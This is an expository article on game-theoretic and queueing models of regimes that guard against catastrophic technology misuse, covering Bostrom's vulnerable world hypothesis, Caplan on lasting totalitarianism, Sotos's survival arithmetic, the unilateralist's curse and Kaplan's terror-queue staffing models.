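# Game-theoretic models of control regimes against catastrophic misuse of technology

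## What a control regime is and the two ways it can fail

A control regime is the set of rules, detection, response and oversight that a society uses to prevent a dangerous use of technology. Inspectors who check that civilian nuclear fuel stays out of weapons work within one, as do officials who license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Most such regimes can tolerate an occasional lapse, but one that guards against the end of civilisation can't, and the powers it would need to avoid any lapse are large enough to be dangerous themselves. So it can fail in two ways. It may be too weak to stop somebody from causing the catastrophe, or the people who run it may turn its powers on everyone else and keep them. The second failure is oppression, which here means lasting rule by controllers whom the ruled can neither remove nor restrain.

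### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He gives the example of the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but this is a fact about nature that physicists had to discover. If running a current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough, no government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

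The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

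- States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everybody condemns.
- No dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where states see their vital security at stake.
- Motives vary as widely as human motives do. Many actors want money, power or comfort, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

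Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who does the damage and why.

| Type | How the damage comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody intends harm, but the technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment converts the planet into "strange matter" |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes", the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
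| 2a | A few powerful actors have an incentive to use destructive power | "Safe first strike", where whoever attacks first survives |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing a little damage | "Worse global warming", with a far more sensitive climate |

The apocalyptic residual, people with values so unusual that they would choose to blow up a city despite great harm to themselves, belongs to Type 1. Ordinary people with ordinary motives would cause a Type 2 disaster. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is in the residual and can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

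Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) named the rough converse the Friendly World Hypothesis and offered a reason why a history without catastrophe proves little. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each coated in a thin film of oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire is. Random events might never have ignited the magnesium, but once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, any of them could deliberately start a fire that would spread across the surface, because magnesium burns in carbon dioxide.

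Bostrom considers four possible responses. He thinks stopping technological development altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe, although slowing the most dangerous work can gain time. Changing people's motives helps less than one would expect. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows even roughly how many willing attackers devastation would take. For illustration, halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, halving would change the outcome in about 10 per cent of cases, and if it is spread over six, in about 5 per cent.

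Two general remedies remain. *Preventive policing* is a state's capacity to stop any individual or small group, including people whom no punishment deters, from carrying out a highly illegal act. *Global governance* is the capacity to make states cooperate when they have strong reasons to defect. Type 1 calls mainly for preventive policing and Type 2a mainly for global governance, but some cases need both. If a single misuse of a biological technology could kill billions, one state that declined to police its own territory would endanger all the others. Critics have objected to both remedies, and Bostrom himself writes of the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which the machinery of control is already in place and someone only has to start using it.

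### Rule that never ends

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes a chapter on this opposite danger by the economist Bryan Caplan. Totalitarian governments, which try to remake human behaviour through terror and total control of public life, have so far been short-lived. Caplan concludes that this was largely an accident rather than inherent in such governments. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their hold was most secure while millions starved.

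Caplan argues that succession undid the Soviet and Maoist systems. New leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, in large part because high officials could see that people in freer neighbouring countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian government could prevent such demoralising comparisons by shutting its border, but it would then stop learning and eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no other countries to be compared with or to fall behind. Technology could also help a totalitarian government last, since life extension would postpone succession and brain scans could expose secret sceptics inside the ruling party.

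Caplan grants that surveillance makes dissent easier to root out, but he doubts that it would make totalitarian rule last longer, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a nation afraid after Stalin. If he is right, global governance is the more dangerous of Bostrom's two remedies. That inference is uncertain, though, because surveillance that covers officials as closely as citizens might expose the sceptics Caplan counts on.

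Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20 per cent chance, because 25 per cent of 20 per cent is 5 per cent. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect better against totalitarianism than the present order does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that it might later become totalitarian, with no free country left outside it.

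These numbers are guesses, as Caplan says. He has very few cases to reason from, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one case. On Econlib (2008) he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. The estimate covers only the most extreme kind of oppression. Ordinary authoritarian rule, which requires less of its subjects and can tolerate contact with the outside world, has lasted well by his account.

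### The four parts of a regime

Suppose a company sells a desktop kiln for making industrial coatings, and an engineer then finds a way to turn it, in about ten days, into something that can destroy a city. The kiln and the numbers that follow are imaginary.

Parliament first sets the *rule*, which bans the rebuilding and requires every owner to register. *Detection* means finding out who breaks the rule. Shops report sales of spare parts, and inspectors visit workshops. *Response* means acting on what is detected. Police have to seize the kiln before the ten days are up, and that interval is called the response window. *Oversight* means checking the people who run the regime. A judge approves searches, auditors read the agency's files, and voters can remove the minister in charge.

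If inspectors notice 90 per cent of rebuildings and police arrive in time for 80 per cent of those, the regime stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of attempts, and the other 28 per cent succeed. The fraction stopped is the regime's control effectiveness, *c*. It doesn't measure oversight, so a regime can keep raising *c* while its safeguards against abuse weaken. The judge may even lower *c*, if a warrant takes three of the ten days. But without her, an agency that holds a list of owners and may enter their workshops has most of what it needs to harass the opposition. The regime also doesn't bind a neighbouring country where kilns need no registration.

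Bostrom sketches a far more complete regime, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious movements, and officers review the feed and can send a drone or a police unit. Other people and other software monitor the officers. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

### Tools for reasoning about control

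There is no unified model of a control regime. Operations researchers model search and inspection, economists model punishment and incentives, political scientists model treaties and constraints on rulers, and writers on existential risk model the long-run odds of survival. Their assumptions differ, and results from one field do not always hold in another. The fields do share a small vocabulary, mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

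A game has *players*, the actions open to them, and *payoffs*, numbers that express how much each player values each outcome. For example, an inspector may visit a kiln owner who has a commercial reason to cheat. His payoff is 10 if he cheats unnoticed, −40 if she visits while he is cheating, and 0 if he is honest. If she visits with probability *p*, his average payoff from cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 0.2. Visits on slightly more than one day in five therefore deter him. For a member of the apocalyptic residual, no fine outweighs what he wants, so only interception stops him.

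An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose visits are costly and the inspector wants to make one only if the owner is cheating. If she always visits, he stays honest, so she would rather not visit. If she never visits, he cheats, so she would rather visit. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so the equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, where players choose at random with set probabilities. She visits one day in five, which leaves him indifferent between cheating and staying honest, and he cheats some of the time.

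She can do better through *commitment*, which means giving up her freedom to choose later. If she announces visits on 21 per cent of days and a law binds her to it, he does strictly better by being honest, so he stops cheating even though she inspects at almost the same rate as before. This is called inspector leadership, and it works only if he believes that she cannot quietly skip visits once he behaves.

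The standard example for rival states is the *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each state either restrains itself or builds a forbidden weapon. Each cell lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains by arming (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), and the same holds for B. Both therefore arm and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. If arming alone were worth 2 instead of 4, mutual restraint would also be an equilibrium, and a state would arm only out of fear that the other was about to. Bostrom's "safe first strike" could be either game. He says the main attraction of a nuclear first strike is relief from the fear of suffering one, which fits the second game, but he also imagines a world in which a state gains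 by conquest. Inspections that calm fear may be enough in the second game, but in the first, a prisoners' dilemma, somebody must also penalize arming.

A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an irreversible event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small rates add up over time. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without the event is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is about 90 per cent. Rates also make it easier to compare estimates that cover different periods. Caplan's 5 per cent risk of stable totalitarianism covers a thousand years, which comes to about 0.5 per cent per century if spread evenly. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours used what it calls a highly simplified calculation to put the risk below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. The two estimates roughly agree, though both are guesses and their definitions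 differ somewhat.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Writers on all these subjects use "stable" in at least three senses. In game theory the word usually means that nobody gains by deviating. Bad arrangements can be stable in this sense, such as the arms race in the table or a dictatorship in which no official dares to be the first to disobey.

It can also mean that the regime recovers from a shock. In the milder version of the arms game, two states may refrain from arming for decades, each willing to continue as long as the other does. Then one arms in response to a false alarm. The other follows, and now neither gains by disarming alone. Mutual restraint was an equilibrium, but nothing in the game restores it after such a mistake.

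The most demanding meaning is survival through changes in technology and power. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive an attack and strike back, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find, and many strategists credit this with preventing war between them. Bostrom points out that a technology for tracking submarines could have undermined this deterrence even if neither government had become more aggressive. Caplan's question about totalitarian rule also concerns this kind of survival. The Soviet system survived famine and a German invasion, and for decades hardly anyone inside it could gain by rebelling, but it collapsed after a reformer became leader.

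## How effective control must be when many actors can cause a catastrophe

When thousands of people can each cause a catastrophe, a control regime has to stop nearly every attempt. A simple model by the physician John Sotos can be used to calculate what fraction it must stop. He introduced the model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) and used it again in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), an essay arguing that a superintelligent machine would merely join a long list of actors able to end civilisation. Sotos was writing about engineered plagues, but the mathematics applies to any technology of Bostrom's Type 1.

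### From capable actors to years of survival

Suppose that *E* actors can each end civilisation and that each has the same probability *P* of doing so in any given year. If they behave independently, the probability that none of them does so is (1 − *P*)ᴱ over one year and (1 − *P*)ᴱʸ over *y* years. Setting the second expression equal to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time, ln 0.5 / (*E* ln(1 − *P*)). For small *P*, ln(1 − *P*) is about −*P*, so the median is about 0.7/(*EP*). Sotos calculates a median of 231 years for 3,000 actors with a *P* of one in a million, and 23 years for 30,000 actors at the same *P*.

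Sotos estimated *E* for biotechnology by counting publications. Between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 people wrote five or more articles that PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, lists with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, the median time to collapse would be 3.8 years. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, which Sotos thinks is probably too low. But if these inputs had applied since the end of 2015, the chance of reaching late 2026 without a collapse would have been about one in seven, which is evidence against them, though not decisive. His 2019 paper gives a median of decades to centuries, even with values for the human factors that he considers optimistic. With 180,000 actors, a median of one century would require a *P* of about one in 26 million.

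The mathematician Joshua Cooper had proposed a similar mechanism in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) to explain why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations. He argued that any species that reaches space will almost immediately learn to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos counts any profound loss of technological capacity as the end of civilisation, so his version does not require extinction.

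How long a civilisation would survive such a mechanism depends on how many people could use it and how likely each is to try and succeed. If, for illustration, the mean lifetime were 8,000 years and the hazard were constant, the median would be about 5,500 years (69 per cent of the mean), compared with 3.8 years under Sotos's inputs. The hazard would be about 0.0125 per cent a year, roughly 1,400 times lower than under his inputs. If each capable actor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of trying and succeeding, only 125 of them would produce that hazard.

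### The required effectiveness

A regime that stops a fraction *c* of the acts that would otherwise end civilisation lowers the hazard from *EP* to *EP*(1 − *c*). The control figures below are illustrative and don't come from Sotos.

With Sotos's inputs, *EP* is 0.18, or one catastrophic act every five and a half years on average. For a median time to catastrophe of 1,000 years, the annual hazard must fall to about 0.0007. That means 1 − *c* can be at most 0.0007/0.18, or roughly 0.004, so *c* must be about 99.6 per cent. The regime would face about 180 attempts in those thousand years and could let through only about one in 260. The formula does not model detection and response, which determine whether anyone could find and stop that many.

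The imaginary kiln regime, which stopped 72 per cent of attempts, would lengthen the median from 3.8 years to just under 14. Stopping 99 per cent would lengthen it to about 385 years. Going from 99 to about 99.6 per cent, which brings the median to 1,000 years, adds more years than the first 99 points do. Even a 1,000-year median leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first century. Cutting that chance to 1 per cent requires a *c* of about 99.94 per cent.

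How effective control must be depends heavily on who counts as capable of causing a catastrophe. Sotos also considered the case where knowledge is not enough and an attacker would need a fortune to hire scientists and buy equipment. For this case, he counted people and families by wealth, mostly from the 2021 Forbes list.

| Who is capable | *E* | Median without control | *c* for a 1,000-year median | *c* for a 10,000-year median |
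|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of five or more articles | 180,000 | 3.8 years | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| Owners of $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years | 75% | 97.5% |
| Owners of $10 billion | 228 | about 3,000 years | no control needed | 70% |
| Owners of $50 billion | about 24 | about 29,000 years | no control needed | no control needed |

The 99.6 per cent requirement is therefore only as reliable as the publication count. The count may include authors who contributed statistics or patient samples to five papers but could not engineer anything, and it may miss people in companies and military laboratories who publish nothing. Sotos admits that "sophisticated knowledge" has no clear definition and calls the count a proxy.

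In the formula, halving *E* or *P* lowers the hazard as much as halving the share of attempts that get through. This can be consistent with Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because halving matters only when the hazard is neither very high nor very low. In the high case, halving *E* doubles the median from 3.8 years to 7.7, which is still far short of a century. If *EP* was tiny to begin with, civilisation would probably have survived anyway. Bostrom doesn't know whether the world is in the middle range.

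### Success, independence and change over time

Sotos's *P* is the chance of ending civilisation, so it counts only attempts that succeed. If one in a million is instead the chance of an attempt, and one attempt in ten succeeds, the median rises to 38 years and the required *c* falls to about 96 per cent. Sotos expects defence to lag behind attack in biotechnology, partly because microbes can spread widely before a countermeasure is ready. This is a reason to fear that the success rate would be high, but it doesn't prove that it would be.

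Without control, it is pessimistic to assume that actors behave independently. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is 18 per cent, and independence already gives 16.5 per cent. If actors copied each other or worked in groups, their acts would cluster in some years and leave more years with none. Under a control regime, clustering can do harm, because ten simultaneous attempts may overwhelm the police, or a single flaw may let all ten through in a common-cause failure, where one event defeats several controls at once.

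A constant *P* treats each capable person as a new, independent risk every year. Membership of Bostrom's residual, however, depends on character, which changes slowly. If one person in a million belongs to it for life, a group of 180,000 most likely contains no members, and only newcomers bring new risk. With 30-year careers, about 6,000 people would join the group each year. If every newcomer in the residual succeeded once, the hazard would be 0.6 per cent a year, the median time to catastrophe 115 years and the required *c* about 88 per cent. Nobody has data to show whether "one in a million" should be each person's annual risk or the share of people who belong to the residual for life.

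Assuming a constant *E* errs in the other direction. Sotos expects the number of capable people to grow as software takes over more of the expertise that biological work now requires. If a regime keeps stopping 99.6 per cent of attempts while *E* grows by 5 per cent a year, the median falls from 1,000 years to about 80. To keep the hazard constant, the regime would have to halve the share of attempts it misses every 14 years.

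### Differences between actors and uncertainty about all of them

According to Sotos, variation in *P* among actors shortens survival, but only slightly if the average stays the same. Two actors with a 10 per cent chance each leave civilisation an 81 per cent chance of getting through the year, while one actor with a 20 per cent chance and one harmless actor leave it an 80 per cent chance. An appendix to his essay shows that the probabilities can be added together with little error as long as no actor's *P* exceeds about 0.1, so one actor who is three times as dangerous as the others has about the same effect as three of them.

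When actors differ, reasoning from a typical one understates the risk because it ignores the extremes. Sotos calculates that if one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of one in a million, the median survival time would drop from 251 years to 4.2. Milder differences also matter. If half of the 180,000 authors have a *P* of one in 10 million and the other half one in 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is still one in a million, but the average is five times that and the median survival time is about nine months.

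Uncertainty about a single *P* that all actors share has the opposite effect. If *P* is certainly one in a million, the chance of surviving ten years is 17 per cent. If it is instead either 0.1 or 1.9 in a million, with equal odds, the average *P* is the same, but the chance of surviving is 84 per cent in the good case and 3 per cent in the bad one, for an average of 43 per cent. The average rises because a 17 per cent chance of survival can increase much more than it can decrease. This does little to help anyone designing a regime, since in the bad case a 1,000-year median requires a *c* of 99.8 per cent.

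*Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) considers civilisations that all face the same unknown number of threats. If half of all civilisations survive each threat and there are exactly three threats, one civilisation in eight survives them all. If three is instead the average of a distribution with a long tail, the paper's formula gives a 40 per cent chance of survival (the paper prints 0.8, apparently a slip). Gerig and colleagues then argue that this estimate is much too high. If many civilisations survived and grew huge, a randomly chosen observer would probably live in one of them, so our living in a small, young civilisation suggests that few do. If survivors have a billion times as many members as other civilisations, the 40 per cent falls to about four in a million. The argument is contested, and Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about an assumption that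 would cancel this update entirely.

### Actors who mean well

Well-meaning people can also contribute to *P*. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group whose members all want only the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful and each of *N* members independently mistakes it for a good one with probability *p*, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This has the same form as Sotos's formula for a single year.

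If 100 actors each independently have a 1 per cent chance of misjudging and acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, where the true value of acting lies one standard deviation of the error below zero, the chance is about half with only four actors. They call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. One of their cases is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew it, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of a magazine, the *Progressive*, then pieced it together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

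Unlike the apocalyptic residual, well-meaning actors may hold back if given a good argument. They can demand a larger expected benefit when more others are able to act, or accept a majority vote, and neither requires surveillance. With five members in the example just given, at least one would wrongly go ahead 58 per cent of the time, but a majority would be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they had agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

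Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions limit the curse in most areas of life. A chemist who wrongly promotes a drug candidate does little harm, because many later stages exist to catch its side effects. Armstrong considers the curse serious for rare extreme harms, badly regulated fields and new technologies. A newly invented black-ball technology, in Bostrom's sense, would probably fit all three categories.

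Conformity also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks opposed by their contemporaries seem to have started much of what people now regard as progress, though successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also describe the reverse problem, in which one pessimist can block what everyone else rightly wants, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. A control regime that needs unanimous consent would have this problem.

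### Why a constant hazard is never low enough

A regime with a median lifetime of 1,000 years has a 25 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 years and about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. Sotos's 2019 paper makes the same point about a large population of civilisations. After 80 median lifetimes, only one in 10²⁴ remains, because 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. A better regime is likely to last longer, but its chance of surviving forever is zero as long as the yearly hazard stays at any fixed level above zero.

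Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly hazard shrinks fast enough. If the hazards in successive years are *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, each below 1, the chance of surviving them all is the product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…, which is above zero exactly when the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … is finite. If the sum grows without limit, the product is zero, because 1 − *h* is never more than e⁻ʰ, and so the chance of surviving any number of years is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards in those years. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some year add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that year can't exceed their sum, so civilisation survives the rest with a probability above one half, and its chance of reaching that year is above zero because each hazard is below 1.

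Hazards can fall forever and still fail this test. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* years is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is one half. Failure can also be extremely slow. Hazards of 1 per cent, then a half, then a third of a per cent and so on have an infinite sum, yet they leave an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million years. For any finite period, what matters is the sum of the hazards over that period.

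With control included, the sum of *EP*(1 − *c*) over all future years must stay finite. Using Sotos's inputs again, a regime that initially stops 99.6 per cent of attempts, and every century halves the share it misses, would have about a 90 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe forever. If *E* grows by 5 per cent a year, the share missed must keep shrinking faster than *E* grows. A civilisation might avoid this requirement by spreading so widely that no single act could end it. Sotos's explanation of why we have not detected aliens assumes that they develop biotechnology before they spread that far. Lasting oppression is also irreversible, so its yearly hazard belongs in the same sum.

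## Detection: how much surveillance finds and what it misses

A regime that has to stop 99.6 per cent of attempts, as Sotos's inputs would require, must first find nearly all of them. In *Terror Queues* (2010), Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to model how undercover agents find terrorist plots. Plots are the customers and agents are the servers, but the plots are hidden, so agents can be idle while plots go undetected. Kaplan modelled ordinary terrorism, which a country can survive many times, but his equations apply to any forbidden project that takes time to prepare in secret.

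### The terror queue

Plotters start new plots at random, on average α per year. An undetected plot matures into an attack at rate μ, so preparation takes 1/μ years on average. The government employs *f* agents, where an "agent" may be a team that includes informants. A free agent finds any given plot at rate δ per year. She then stays with it and can't look for others until the police break it up, which takes 1/ρ years on average.

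Let *X* be the number of undetected plots and *Y* the number that agents have found but police have not yet broken up. *Y* is also the number of busy agents, which leaves *f* − *Y* free to search. Two equations describe the flow:

d*X*/d*t* = α − μ*X* − δ*X*(*f* − *Y*)

d*Y*/d*t* = δ*X*(*f* − *Y*) − ρ*Y*

*X* grows as plotters start new plots and shrinks as plots mature into attacks or agents find them. *Y* grows as agents find plots and shrinks as police break them up.

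In Kaplan's example, plotters start 100 plots a year and need a year on average to carry them out. Each free agent makes 0.1 detections per plot per year, breaking up a plot takes an agent three months (ρ = 4), and there are 30 agents. The system settles at 40 undetected plots and 15 busy agents. Each year the 15 free agents then find 0.1 × 40 × 15 = 60 plots, the 15 busy agents break up 15 × 4 = 60, and the other 40 become attacks. Control effectiveness is therefore 60 per cent. If the agents start work when 100 plots are under way, the numbers of undetected plots and busy agents take about two years to get 95 per cent of the way to these levels.

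Kaplan assumes that a plot never succeeds once an agent has found it. This is plausible if the agent has joined the plot. The research institute IIASA (2014) gives the example of a man who tried to blow up a van outside the New York Federal Reserve Bank in 2012 with a fake bomb supplied by FBI agents posing as fellow jihadists. Without such access, the assumption is optimistic. If plots in Kaplan's example kept maturing at the same rate while agents gathered evidence, one in five of the plots they had found would succeed before the police acted, and no number of agents could raise *c* above 80 per cent.

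An agency cannot count the plots it has missed, so Kaplan tried to infer their number from the number of busy agents. In his example, two extra busy agents suggest about one more undetected plot. The correlation is only 0.21, however, so knowing how many agents are busy narrows the standard deviation of the number of undetected plots only from 6.8 to 6.7. Long-run averages are more informative, because an agency can calculate its detection rate from the total numbers of attacks that succeeded and plots it stopped. But an agency guarding against the end of civilisation would have no successful attacks to count, and the absence of attacks could mean either that it catches everyone or that nobody has tried.

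### Why the last percentages cost the most

Kaplan (2013), in *Staffing models for covert counterterrorism agencies*, turned the problem round and asked how many agents it takes to stop a chosen share of plots. The answer follows from the steady state, in which neither *X* nor *Y* changes. If the regime stops a share *c*, police break up α*c* plots a year, so *Y* = α*c*/ρ. The remaining α(1 − *c*) plots mature, so *X* = α(1 − *c*)/μ. Free agents have to find α*c* plots a year, which means δ*X*(*f* − *Y*) = α*c*. Substituting for *X* and *Y* gives

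*f* = α*c*/ρ + (μ/δ) × *c*/(1 − *c*)

where α*c*/ρ is the number of busy agents and the rest are searching. The table applies this formula to Kaplan's inputs.

| Share stopped | Busy agents | Searching agents | Total | Undetected plots at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 99% | 25 | 990 | about 1,015 | 1 |
| 99.6% | 25 | 2,490 | about 2,515 | 0.4 |

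Raising the share of plots detected from 60 to 80 per cent takes 30 more agents, while raising it from 99 to 99.6 per cent takes 1,500 more. The odds that a plot is discovered before it matures are proportional to the number of agents free to search. Those odds are 3 to 2 at 60 per cent detection, but must reach 249 to 1 at 99.6 per cent. Higher detection also leaves fewer plots to find, so a searching agent who finds four a year at 60 per cent finds only one every 25 years at 99.6 per cent.

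The number of plots barely affects how many agents it takes to stop nearly all of them. If plotters started one plot a decade instead of 100 a year, stopping 99.6 per cent would still take 2,490 agents, because someone has to be close enough to notice each plot soon after it begins. Breaking up plots faster would save at most 25 agents, but doubling δ or the time an attack takes to prepare would halve the 2,490. Kaplan cites Israel's checkpoints in the West Bank as a measure that can lengthen preparation. Shorter preparation requires more agents. The imaginary kiln takes about ten days to rebuild, and with Kaplan's δ, finding 99.6 per cent of rebuildings would take some 91,000 searching agents.

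These totals depend on how preparation times vary. Kaplan uses an exponential distribution. With a mean of one year, 0.4 per cent of plots are ready within a day and a half, so a regime that may miss only 0.4 per cent has to find plots extremely quickly. If every plot instead took exactly a year, and agents were equally likely to find it on any day, it would escape *F* searching agents with probability e raised to −δ*F*. About 55 searching agents would then catch 99.6 per cent of plots, and the whole force would number 80 instead of 2,515.

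Kaplan (2013), in *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots*, gave a reason to keep the higher figure. He showed that the staffing formula still holds if a plot's chance of being detected at each moment is proportional to its chance of becoming an attack at that moment. Plotters probably do more that an agent could notice as the attack approaches, and Kaplan found American data consistent with this pattern. If catastrophic plots follow the same pattern, agents would find most of them late, when the police have least time to respond. A technology whose preparation leaves traces steadily over many months would be far easier to police.

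### The American record

Those data come from Kaplan (2012), *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*. He used federal prosecutions and other records to identify 35 jihadi plots to attack Americans between September 2001 and June 2011. Seven ended in an attempted or completed attack and 28 in arrests, so the authorities stopped 80 per cent of them.

The start of a plot is hard to date, so Kaplan used court papers to find the earliest and latest likely dates. The men who planned to attack the Fort Dix army base, for example, trained with firearms in January 2006, and one of them surveyed the base that August. Kaplan concluded that the plot had begun between those dates. He could do this for 30 of the 35 plots and estimated a mean duration of 270 days, with 95 per cent of plots lasting between 33 and 750 days. Multiplying 270 days by the rate of new plots gives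 an average of 2.6 plots in progress at any time.

According to IIASA, Kaplan's model implies that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the detection rate from 80 to 89 per cent. That would double the odds of detection, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. By the same reasoning, the FBI would need about 62 times as many agents to reach 99.6 per cent. It had 2,398 special agents working on terrorism in 2004, so it would need nearly 150,000, more than twelve times its entire force of special agents that year.

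The 80 per cent is uncertain. Kaplan leaves out plots that fizzled, and some of the plots he counts might have fizzled too if the authorities had not intervened. In a plot against synagogues in the Bronx, an informant posed as an agent of a Pakistani terrorist organisation and became a critical member of the group. Nobody knows whether the others would have attacked without him. If many of the arrests were in cases like this, agents found less than 80 per cent of the plots that could have succeeded.

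### How many agents are worth paying for

Kaplan did not think governments should try to detect every terror plot. *Socially efficient detection of terror plots* (Kaplan, 2015) compares the cost of agents with the benefit of preventing attacks. In a post for Oxford University Press's blog, Kaplan put the best number of agents for the United States at 2,080, fewer than the FBI already had in 2004.

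That figure is for attacks of ordinary size. In a simplified version of the model that ignores busy agents, the best share to miss is inversely proportional to the square root of the damage one attack does. If missing 20 per cent is right for ordinary terrorism, missing 0.4 per cent is right for attacks 2,500 times as harmful. An attack that killed billions and ended civilisation would be far worse than that, so the reasoning that supports a modest force against ordinary bombers would support an enormous one to prevent it, if we ignore the danger of the force itself.

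Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal control of a terror queue*, let the number of agents change over time and looked for the staffing path that minimizes the total cost of attacks and prevention. The best number of agents is generally not proportional to the number of undetected plots. A government should deploy many agents when terrorists are moderately efficient at mounting attacks. It should deploy relatively few when terrorists are inefficient, because slow plotters give agents many chances to find them, and also when terrorists are highly efficient, because agents then accomplish little. Deploying few agents against highly efficient terrorists makes sense only if society can absorb the attacks that get through. If those attacks could be catastrophic, the money saved on agents would not make up for the harm, and the government would have to slow preparation down, for instance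 by restricting materials.

Seidl and colleagues also examined a rule that the number of successful attacks must never increase. Under this rule, society can end up in any of a range of steady states, some of which cost much more than a policy that accepts a temporary rise in attacks. A regime meant to prevent irreversible catastrophe can't accept such a rise, so it may have to bear the higher cost.

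### False alarms

The model so far assumes that every plot agents detect is real. *Terror Queues* also covers false alarms, in which an innocent person or a deliberate decoy occupies an agent. If each free agent picks up *s* false leads a year and takes 1/*r* years to recognise each one as false, the effect on real plots is the same as multiplying the detection rate δ by *r*/(*r* + *s*). When agents spend as much time on false leads as on searching, this halves the effective detection rate, and stopping 99.6 per cent of plots in Kaplan's first example requires about 5,000 agents.

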